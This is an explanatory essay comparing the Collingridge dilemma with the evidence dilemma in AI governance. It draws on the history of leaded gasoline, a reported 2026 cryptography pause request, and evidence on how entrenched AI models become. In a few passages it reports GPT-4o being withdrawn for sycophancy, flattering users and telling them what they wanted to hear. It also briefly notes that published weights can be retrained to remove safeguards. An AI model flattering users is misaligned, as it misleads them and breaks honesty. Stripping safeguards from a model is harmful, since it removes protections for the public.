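# The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma in AI governance

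## What the two dilemmas say

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem in governing technology that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gave the name "evidence dilemma" to a similar problem with general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and operating a computer. Policymakers who act early on an AI risk have little evidence and may make useless or harmful rules. If they wait for stronger evidence, people may come to harm in the meantime.

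The American government faced a decision of this kind in 2026, over the encryption that keeps messages and payments secret. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work, although it had not yet harmed anyone. It is unclear whether all of them complied.

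The timing favored the request. Few companies held the results, so a restriction would bind few organizations, and intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. But there was also a serious case against a pause. In a joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said that these posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards on their models, but they announced no pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, a pause could do harm by holding back the people who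 repair systems while attackers carry on.

There was no damage to examine, so nobody could settle the disagreement that way. Officials had to guess how close the companies were to a working attack and how soon someone else would have one.

### Collingridge's information problem and power problem

Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Birmingham, set out the dilemma in the book *The Social Control of Technology*. In its best-known sentence, Collingridge wrote that when change is easy, "the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once "the need for change is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming." *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation, quotes the sentence and argues that AI makes matters worse because companies keep deploying it in high-stakes sectors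 where people may recognize the bad consequences only after significant harm.

The Collingridge dilemma combines an information problem with a power problem. The information problem is that nobody can know a technology's effects well until people have developed it and use it widely. The power problem is that once a technology is widely used, changing it is slow and expensive, and people resist. Entrenchment links the two problems. Other products, habits, investments and interests come to depend on the technology, which makes it more expensive to change.

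The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, traces Collingridge's argument to two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. People must know that the technology has or will have these effects, and they must be able to change it. Collingridge argued that the two conditions rarely hold at the same time, but he never set this out as a formal argument. In Croy's formal version, a technology is either at an early stage, when control is impossible because nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when control is not feasible because change is expensive and difficult. Collingridge's example was the car, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effect on the air.

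The strict version of the argument is too strong. Croy objects that many technologies, perhaps most, are somewhere between the two stages, where people can make reliable predictions to varying degrees. Historical evidence also counts against the strict version. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that civil aviation has been extraordinarily safe for decades, and that estimated annual deaths from coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. New technologies often do harm through old and well-understood mechanisms, such as smoke, which regulators can anticipate. The article keeps a weaker claim, that there is a tension between knowledge and control, and that it is stronger for some technologies than for others. Its list of hard cases includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined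 technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI fairly well.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless either, and he devoted much of his work to ways around it. Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with that work.

### The evidence dilemma in the International AI Safety Report

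The *International AI Safety Report* began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific review of the risks of advanced AI. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it and provided a secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full edition, and a panel of nominees from about 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations advised on the content. The United States had a nominee on the 2025 panel but is not among the countries listed in the 2026 edition.

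The writers make the final decisions about the text. The British government states on its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that neither industry nor any government influenced the content, although companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed it. Both editions summarize research and make no specific policy recommendations. The evidence dilemma therefore describes the situation policymakers are in, and people who want early rules and people who want to wait can both accept it. The contributors disagree about how fast AI will advance and how large the risks are.

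In the 2025 edition, the evidence dilemma arises because AI sometimes advances rapidly and unexpectedly, so policymakers will often have to weigh benefits and risks without a large body of scientific evidence. Early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities increase suddenly and the risks increase with them. Bengio gives the example of students using general-purpose AI to cheat on schoolwork, which went from negligible to widespread within a year and left little time to study the problem first. Preparation becomes more useful than reaction the faster a risk emerges.

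In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) keep this structure but describe the harms differently. They write in the executive summary that acting too early "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", and add in the introduction that the interventions may be "even harmful". Waiting for conclusive data can leave society "vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". They attribute the dilemma to capabilities changing faster than evidence about their effects on society can be collected and assessed.

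The new wording strengthens the case against acting early. An unnecessary precaution, in the 2025 sense, wastes effort. If it also becomes entrenched, it keeps wasting effort and may block a better rule. The new wording also slightly weakens the case against waiting, since the 2025 edition allowed that mitigation might become impossible and the 2026 summary warns only of vulnerability. A few changed phrases don't establish a change of policy, but the difference matters when citing "the evidence dilemma".

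The 2025 edition also mentions responses, without endorsing any of them. Bengio notes that companies and governments are working on ways to spot risks early and on frameworks for managing them, which may ease the dilemma. Some frameworks trigger particular protective measures when new signs of a risk appear. Others require developers to produce evidence that a new model is safe before they release it. When evidence is missing, a developer can carry on under the first kind of framework but has to hold back the release under the second.

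Policy writers have taken up the term quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the dilemma and draws directly on the international report for its account of the state of AI. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) concludes from the dilemma that governments cannot wait for definitive proof about every risk, and that speculation alone does not justify broad, undifferentiated restrictions. Few people would defend either extreme, though, and the hard decisions, including the encryption request, fall between them.

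### Where the two dilemmas differ

The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma overlap, but they identify different dangers in waiting. For Collingridge, the danger is that the technology becomes entrenched, so by the time people know what they want to change, changing it is difficult and expensive. In the *International AI Safety Report*, the danger is mainly that harm may occur before the evidence arrives. Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose the government could make AI companies stop their cryptographic research at any time, without expense or difficulty. Delay would not weaken its control, but a stolen result could still expose private messages while officials waited for proof. A technology can also cause harm slowly and visibly, so that no one is surprised, and still be very hard to change.

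The two dilemmas also differ over early action. In Collingridge's version, too little is known about the harm to justify control. Bengio and colleagues worry that if policymakers act anyway, their rules may become entrenched, just as a technology can. Companies build compliance departments around a rule, and officials defend it. Collingridge's sentence covers only the entrenchment of technology, which is a reason to act early. The entrenchment of rules is a reason to hesitate, or at least to write early rules in a form that later officials can undo.

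The two dilemmas also differ in how they treat time. Collingridge compares the early and late stages of a single technology, and the car went from one to the other once, over decades. The evidence dilemma compares the speed of AI development with the speed of research on its effects, and it can return with every new model. This happened with the 2025 edition. Writing ended on December 5, 2024, and before the report appeared the following month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming and reasoning. One result was a breakthrough that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written, and that there was as yet no evidence about the model's effects in the real world.

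Not everything starts again with each model. Researchers carry over what they learned from the last one, and dependence on AI accumulates. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI when the 2026 edition came out. AI can therefore be at an early and a late stage at the same time, which Collingridge's sequence does not allow for. Its newest abilities are too new for anyone to know their effects, yet they arrive in products people already rely on.

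### The precautionary principle and the pacing problem

Two older ideas often come up in the same discussions. One is the precautionary principle, a rule about what to do under uncertainty. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under a stronger version, society would reject an innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm. The philosopher Max More objects that the principle is good only for stopping progress, and the writer Kevin Kelly argues that it is biased against anything new.

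The precautionary principle is a rule for acting in the predicament that the two dilemmas describe. The strong version resolves the evidence dilemma in advance, in favor of early action, and ignores the harm that bad rules can do. Requiring evidence of safety before release is similar, though evidence of safety is a lower bar than proof of no harm. The more modest Rio version rules out lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but it calls only for cost-effective measures, and judging whether a measure is cost-effective raises the information problem again. In the encryption case, for example, the two sides disagreed about whether a pause would protect anyone.

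The pacing problem is the observation that law changes more slowly than technology. Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), Adam Thierer regards Collingridge's dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem, with more stress on social forces and a built-in preference for controlling technologies early. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues treat the pacing problem as a separate problem that makes the dilemma worse.

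Keeping them apart seems right, because a parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem but still wouldn't know what to put in the law. The encryption episode is close to this. According to VandeHei, the NSA already scrutinizes unreleased models and occasionally slows them, in what amounts to a secret regulatory regime, so the government could make its request without waiting for a new statute, but it lacked knowledge. Safeguards are also slow to implement, and a statute does not supply them. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Bengio describes the gap between the pace of the technology and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" as a critical challenge.

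### The questions a decision-maker has to answer

An official weighing the request to the AI companies would first need a way to decide under ignorance, when even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to find and easy to correct. To apply this advice, the official has to estimate how much harder the technology will be to change in a year or two than it is today, what people would learn by waiting, and whether they would learn it in time to use it. The official needs these estimates before comparing the drawbacks of acting now with those of waiting.

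If acting looks better than waiting, the next question is how much evidence a restriction should require, and whether companies or the government should have to produce it. The last question is which measures are suitable while evidence is still limited. The government could require developers to test and report, to produce more evidence. It could set stronger measures in advance that take effect if a stated danger sign appears. Or it could restrict the work now, under a rule that it can easily revise.

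## Collingridge's argument and his advice for deciding under ignorance

### Why better forecasting will not solve the problem

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge (1980) argues that people should put their effort into keeping a technology controllable after it has matured. He thought it was a mistake to start by asking for a better forecast, as an official deciding on the encryption request probably would.

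Collingridge's argument begins with the information problem. A technology's effects are hard to predict because they depend on who adopts it, how they change their habits and what other people invent later. Engineers can understand an engine perfectly and still have little idea what a country full of cars will be like. More research on the engine won't help much, because some of the things that will shape the outcome do not exist yet.

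This undermines the usual method of making decisions under risk, in which the decision-maker lists each option's possible outcomes, estimates the probability and value of each, and multiplies the two. The sum of these products is the option's expected value, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value. In a decision under ignorance, the list is incomplete, and the missing outcomes may be the ones that matter most. When leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923, nobody could have listed the damage lead would do to catalytic converters, the exhaust-cleaning devices that carmakers adopted about fifty years later. That damage was a major reason leaded gasoline fell out of use.

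Collingridge also had a philosophical reason for distrusting the method. He followed Karl Popper, who held that people can never prove their theories right, and that they make progress by finding their errors. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge opposed a "justificationist" tradition, in which a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it. This tradition puts pressure on officials to hide what they don't know. In Collingridge's view, a rational decision-maker expects to be wrong, chooses an option whose mistakes will show up, and then looks for them.

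That leaves the power problem. Experience will reveal some of a technology's effects, but that knowledge is useful only if people can still act on it. They can prepare by learning from a class of past decisions, without a forecast for every project. For example, projects that take ten years to build are usually hard to correct.

### Corrigibility, controllability, flexibility and insensitivity to error

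Collingridge proposed several criteria for choosing under ignorance, which are easiest to tell apart in a single example. Suppose an electricity company expects demand to grow and has to decide what to build.

In the definition that Croy quotes from Collingridge, a decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs, which they can eliminate quickly and at little expense. An electricity company that orders one small power plant a year will soon notice if demand stops growing, and can cancel the next order. If it has ordered a single giant plant instead, it may not find out until it has spent most of the money.

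A technology or system is controllable to the extent that people can change the direction of its development effectively, cheaply and quickly, as well as repair particular errors. If the public decides it no longer wants to burn coal, a company with many small generators can replace them one at a time, while a company with two enormous coal stations is stuck with them for longer, even if its managers are willing to change.

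Collingridge called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. Genus and Stirling report that when nobody can estimate this cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they have to abandon them.

Flexibility means keeping future options open. A company that uses several fuels and several suppliers can drop one of them. Insensitivity to error means that a wrong choice makes "little difference to the final pay-off" once people have found and remedied it. Insulating homes comes close to this, because households still have lower heating bills if the forecast of demand is wrong.

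Collingridge regarded making corrigible decisions, choosing controllable systems and keeping options open as descriptions of the same skill. But a decision can be insensitive to error without being corrigible. For example, insulation is hard to remove from a wall, but few people will want to remove it, so an irreversible choice is sometimes safe.

Collingridge admitted that all of this has a price. Small power plants usually produce more expensive electricity than large ones, and spare options cost money to maintain. The company pays this price even if nothing goes wrong, but pays the control cost only when it corrects a mistake.

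### What makes a technology inflexible

Entrenchment is the best-known reason mature technologies resist change, but Collingridge identified several others, including competition. When companies or countries race each other, they tend to concentrate on perfecting the same design. Fewer alternatives survive, and the people with the most influence over the technology lose the habit of criticizing it.

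Scale and lead time, the delay between a decision and its first results, also cause trouble. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs that Collingridge used: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He applied them to prefabricated high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Such projects may be cheap to run per unit of output if they work. If they are mistakes, people learn this only after spending most of the money, and have nothing smaller to fall back on.

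Energy planners can also get caught in what Collingridge called the hedging circle. They fear shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast demand on the high side and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, and the forecast comes true. This makes expanding the existing system look like the cautious choice, although a more decentralized system or better energy efficiency might have been less risky.

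Finally, Collingridge blamed dogmatism, by which he meant how people with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. Experts often contribute to this. Large organizations pay for most of the expertise, a few authorities can dominate a field, and secrecy rules protect important facts from challenge. His example of a dominant authority was Robert Kehoe, an American expert on lead whose findings came to set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

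### Lead in gasoline

Collingridge took a close interest in lead pollution and supervised a doctoral thesis on how to control it. The story began in the early 1920s, when General Motors was second to Ford in car sales and wanted to sell a more powerful engine. The engine suffered from knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. The company's chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound prevented it.

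People already knew that lead was poisonous. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered public health. Midgley replied that it had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. He expected lead to be undetectable on the average street.

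In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey plant died and another 35 showed severe neurological symptoms. New York State banned sales of leaded gasoline, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. The president of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". At the conference, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. He was describing something very close to the Collingridge dilemma, 55 years before Collingridge's book.

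The company suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee studied 252 people over seven months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research. The government never did, and for the next forty years the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive. Officials also heard very little about alternatives. In 1921 Midgley had driven a car on a blend containing 30 percent alcohol and praised the fuel to other engineers, but once the company had invested in lead, he denied that any alternative existed.

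By the mid-1930s at least 70 percent of American gasoline contained lead. McEvoy (1979), in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, the thesis that Collingridge supervised, explains how fuels and engines came to depend on each other. Lead raised the fuel's octane number, which measures its resistance to knock. Higher-octane fuel allowed carmakers to design engines with higher compression, which then needed fuel of still higher octane. In the late 1970s European refineries could normally make premium gasoline of 93 to 95 octane, and added lead to reach the 99 that most European cars required. Lead also protected the valve seats, the surfaces that an engine's valves close against, from wear.

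Change would therefore be slow. McEvoy estimated that refiners would need at least five years to build the plant for lead-free premium gasoline. Switching to engines that could run on lower-octane fuel would take about thirteen years, five to bring suitable cars into production and seven or eight to replace those on the road. Estimates of the extra crude oil needed for lead-free fuel ranged from 3 to 8 percent. Fitting a filter in the exhaust system was a quicker remedy because it required no changes at the refineries. The filter caught half or more of the lead in tests by Britain's only manufacturer of the lead additive, which wanted to keep lead in gasoline.

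The evidence of harm was still in dispute. Kehoe, who ran an industry-funded laboratory, had found lead in Mexican farmers living far from any factory and concluded that such levels were natural and harmless. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this in 1965. Patterson and his colleagues showed that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. But in 1979 McEvoy still judged the evidence of harm from everyday exposure inconclusive. He could not calculate the benefit of removing lead, so he ranked the possible measures by their cost per unit reduction in blood lead. Policymakers could then treat the cost of the best measure as an insurance premium. This is a sensible way to decide under ignorance, but it only identifies the cheapest precaution and doesn't show whether that precaution is worth buying.

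The United States had already acted. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet the new Clean Air Act. Lead ruins these converters. The Environmental Protection Agency separately ordered refiners in 1973 to reduce lead on health grounds. The additive manufacturers sued and eventually lost, after an appeal court held in 1976 that regulation under the Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm." The phase-out took until 1995. Needleman and Gee report that the average blood lead level in American children fell from 13.7 micrograms per deciliter in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000.

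The case supports Collingridge on entrenchment but fits the dilemma imperfectly. In 1925 officials knew enough to be worried, sales had stopped, and there was an alternative. Officials lacked the will to keep investigating more than they lacked foresight. Decades of use then failed to produce the missing knowledge, because the companies funding the research had strong reasons not to find harm. The companies also exaggerated the difficulty of change. In 1973 an industry advertisement compared removing lead to pouring away a million barrels of oil a day, when the government's estimate was 30,000. Germany cut lead sharply in the 1970s, apparently at insignificant cost to its economy.

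### Objections to Collingridge's advice

Croy argues that Collingridge's advice relies on the prediction he had given up on. Corrigibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. Keeping options open has a similar weakness, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and only the desirable ones are worth paying for. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible approach may be more reasonable.

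Collingridge answered that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. This is half right. An official can see that a project with a shorter lead time and smaller units is more flexible than another, but can't tell from this whether the flexibility is worth an extra billion dollars. Croy's more practical amendment is that where knowledge is poor, people should develop a varied set of alternatives and make sure that some of them are corrigible. They can then concentrate on the best as knowledge improves. Croy's example of partial knowledge is the electric car of 1990, whose effects people could foresee far better than those of the car in 1908.

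In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) question three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. They argue that Collingridge never made clear what counts as early or late, and that he pictured innovation as a chain running from science to the market. They also argue that he reduced knowledge to predictions of fact, and imagined control as something authorities impose from outside, as an engineer adjusts a machine. They reply that much research now has a practical purpose from the start, so people can debate that purpose before any consequences appear, and that researchers themselves can help steer a technology.

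The history of leaded gasoline supports some of this. A debate about purposes in 1925 would have asked what the lead was for and whether alcohol could do the same job, but it would not have revealed how low exposure affects children's intelligence, which researchers had to measure. As for power, steering from inside and control from outside worked together. General Motors' choice of catalytic converters helped to remove lead from gasoline, but the company was responding to a law.

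Liebert and Schmidt also worry that Collingridge's criteria, taken seriously, might stop people from developing new technologies at all. Collingridge gave some grounds for this worry, since he thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. The criteria are less likely to block new technologies if people use them to compare options rather than as a test that every option must pass.

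Genus and Stirling see the main gap in Collingridge's advice as political. He wanted people outside the usual circle of experts and companies to have a say, but he never explained how to identify those whom a technology affects, or how to give them real influence over powerful opponents. He thought that learning by trial and error required interest groups to share power, each with a veto. A veto for the Ethyl Corporation would have kept lead in fuel, and the children breathing the exhaust had no say. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between small steps and problems such as climate change, which call for large, urgent action.

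The law professor Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the tension between knowledge and control is deeper than Collingridge described, because it does not depend only on a technology's age. Parson cites research on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and political pressure leads governments to resolve that uncertainty in favor of catching more. More knowledge would not remove the pressure. Midgley's confidence about clean streets suggests that the same thing happens with new technologies.

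Parson is nevertheless more hopeful than Collingridge about what institutions can do with poor knowledge. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as a leading example of the dilemma, yet its safety record has been good. Parson attributes this to redundant safeguards, a small number of competent operators and wide agreement on the need for strict control. The record addresses the fear of accidents but not Collingridge's complaint about scale, since a safe reactor can still be an expensive mistake. Parson also describes how biologists in the 1970s paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger, and then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, though Parson allows that this may have been luck.

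To get round the tension, Parson would let regulators consider disciplined speculation about how people might use a new capability, before the evidence meets scientific standards of proof. Governments would be more willing to impose controls early, even on research, provided they could tighten or loosen them later. Technically competent bodies would get more authority to decide what the rules cover. Parson concedes that this would move some power from elected institutions to experts and make accountability harder. Kehoe's career suggests that delegation is much safer if the experts do not depend on the industry for their money and data, and if outsiders can challenge them.

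Some defenders of free innovation object that the dilemma encourages pre-emptive control, because if a technology only gets harder to control, the obvious conclusion is to restrict it early, before anyone has shown that it does harm. They add that people who call for early intervention are often vague about what they would do. The objection works less well against Collingridge than against people who cite only the dilemma, because his criteria for decisions under ignorance also apply to bans. These critics expect society to muddle through, adapting as it goes. Collingridge took much of his own approach from Charles Lindblom, the political scientist who made "muddling through" respectable, so the two sides have more in common than it seems. They disagree mainly about whether society will stay able to adapt if nobody works to keep it so.

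### A checklist for decisions about AI

The criteria apply to restricting AI as much as to releasing or adopting it. With the critics' amendments, they come down to these questions:

1. What exactly does the decision cover? Parson includes artificial intelligence among the names that lump together very different activities, so a rule aimed at "AI" may catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.
2. What would show that the decision was a mistake, who is looking for it, and who pays them? If only the developer holds the data, discovery may be slow.
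3. How much harm could the mistake do before anyone corrected it? An assistant that drafts letters leaves more room for error than one that can move money.
4. How long would the remedy take, and what would it cost? A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the copies.
5. What alternatives would remain? A hospital that keeps a second supplier, and staff who can do the work without AI, can change its mind.
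6. Would the decision still be worthwhile if the forecast behind it were wrong? Repairing weak encryption is useful whoever discovers the weakness.
7. Does the forecast help to make itself come true? Computing capacity built for expected demand can create the demand.
8. Can people take the decision in smaller steps, such as one government office before all of them, and is there time to do so?
9. Who would suffer from a mistake, and can they force a correction?
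10. What does it cost to keep the decision correctable, and is the likely harm serious enough to justify that?

An option is worrying when it could cause severe harm that people would discover late and could not undo. A poor answer to one question alone is not a reason to reject an option.

The request to pause cryptographic research meets Collingridge's criteria only in part. The government could withdraw it quickly, so the control cost looks low. But because the work is secret, officials might never learn that a pause had helped attackers. Restricting access to the results while defenders continue repairs seems easier to correct, but only as long as the restrictions hold, because nobody can take back stolen results.

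## Estimating how hard AI will be to change later

Some parts of AI will become hard to change sooner than others. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot in a day, but a customer that has built its work around the old model may need months to adjust, and the data center that runs both models will last for years. An official who wants to estimate the size of the power problem therefore has to look separately at the released model, the products built on it, the data centers and contracts behind it, users' habits, and the industry's political influence. Most changes to these are slow or expensive, and a few are impossible.

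### The released model

How easily a developer can change a released model depends mostly on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can retrain it, block certain requests or shut it down for everyone. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives an example from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This kind of correction takes little effort, although it can't undo what people have already done with the model's answers.

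Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because the developer cannot recall the copies or make their owners install a safer version. People can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Sharing the weights with only a few people offers little protection. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download.

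After a dangerous model's weights are published, governments can still forbid companies to offer it as a service and restrict sales of the powerful chips that the largest models need. Old models also lose users as better ones appear. All of this reduces a model's use but does not retrieve the published copies, and it works worst against people who misuse the model in secret. Officials should therefore keep track of what the best published models can already do, because no later decision will make those capabilities unavailable.

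Publishing a model's weights leaves everyone with less control over the model, but it makes users less dependent on the developer and can give them more control over their own work. A hospital that runs its own copy, for example, won't lose the model if the developer retires it.

### Products and organizations that depend on a model

A company that builds a product on a model adapts its instructions to the model's quirks, connects the model to its databases, tests the result and trains its staff. If the model changes, the company has to repeat some of this work. Many products also share the same few models, because training a model is expensive and reusing it is cheap. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn that a small defect in a shared model can spread to everything built on it. They suggest looking at how closely AI systems are connected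 to other systems. A model in a closed setting is less worrying than one that controls the water supply for a data center, where a failure could disrupt other AI systems.

A more direct measure is how long a customer would need to replace its supplier, which the US Department of Defense found out in 2026. It wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on limits concerning mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February the department declared the company a supply chain risk and began to remove its products. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on September 10 that the move was about 90 percent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was part of many systems. It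 stopped using Anthropic's products only in October (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, in Korean, citing the BBC).

Eight months is fairly quick for such a large organization, which suggests that big customers can leave a developer when they have to. But the department had plenty of money, and OpenAI, Google and xAI were available as replacements. Many smaller customers would find switching harder. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the industry's leader may change from month to month.

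The switch did not make the military less dependent on AI in general. An organization can have several AI suppliers and still lose the ability to work without AI. One official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring work into the office without first running it through AI.

### Data centers and contracts

Data centers have several of the features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technology, including heavy capital spending and long lead times. Bengio and colleagues note that by February 2026, developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in them. Once a company has built a data center, it has a strong reason to keep using it even if demand is lower than expected, because shutting it down would not recover most of the money. Lenders, landlords and power suppliers also have an interest in keeping it running.

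Announced spending exaggerates how much is already fixed, because companies can drop a plan much more easily than they can undo construction. Better measures are how much companies have spent, how much they owe under contracts they cannot cancel, and how long those contracts last. Investment in computing makes it harder to reduce the use of AI overall, but it does little to keep any particular model in use, because a data center can run a safer model as easily as a dangerous one.

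### Users' habits and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. In February it reported 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. Paying customers seem to have grown faster in number than users overall, although the two counts may not cover the same groups.

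These figures measure how widely people use ChatGPT, not how much they depend on it. Someone who asks it for recipes, for example, could easily stop. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o provides better evidence about dependence because many people who were using the model objected.

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The next day, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reported that users had expected a new model, but many were very unhappy that OpenAI had removed the old ones at the same time. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users.

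In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13 percent described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 percent described an emotional attachment. One user wrote that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to a creative business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people protested but are weak evidence about the typical user.

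In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first two days and found that 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English posts expressed attachment. Naito concludes that attachment can quickly shorten the period in which companies and regulators can still change a model. However, the study measured only what people wrote, and later events count against the conclusion. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts about the model from August to March, found that the protest peaked around this second removal, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

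This time, users had about two weeks' notice, and OpenAI had since made the newer models warmer and easier to customize. According to the company, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand if it includes people with free accounts, who could not choose the model. Even so, most users had clearly switched to other models. OpenAI also had not withdrawn GPT-4o completely, because developers could still use a fixed version, dated November 2024, in their own software.

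The protest therefore delayed the change by about six months. Such a delay matters if the old model is harmful, and Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* mentions concerns that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI could address some of the risk while it waited, because by September 2025 it could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Users objected to this as well.

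In one important respect, the episode is an easy test of the power problem, because OpenAI wanted to retire the model and had a replacement ready. A regulator might have to overcome resistance from the company as well as its users.

### Political influence

An industry can make change harder by persuading politicians to oppose it. AI companies, executives and investors donated more than $180 million to the industry's political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in total on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9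 million.

This spending shows that the companies are trying hard, but not that they are succeeding. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose a single candidate for Congress, Alex Bores. Then public anger grew over data centers and the threat to jobs, and the networks largely avoided the close races in the general election. As of late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to those races.

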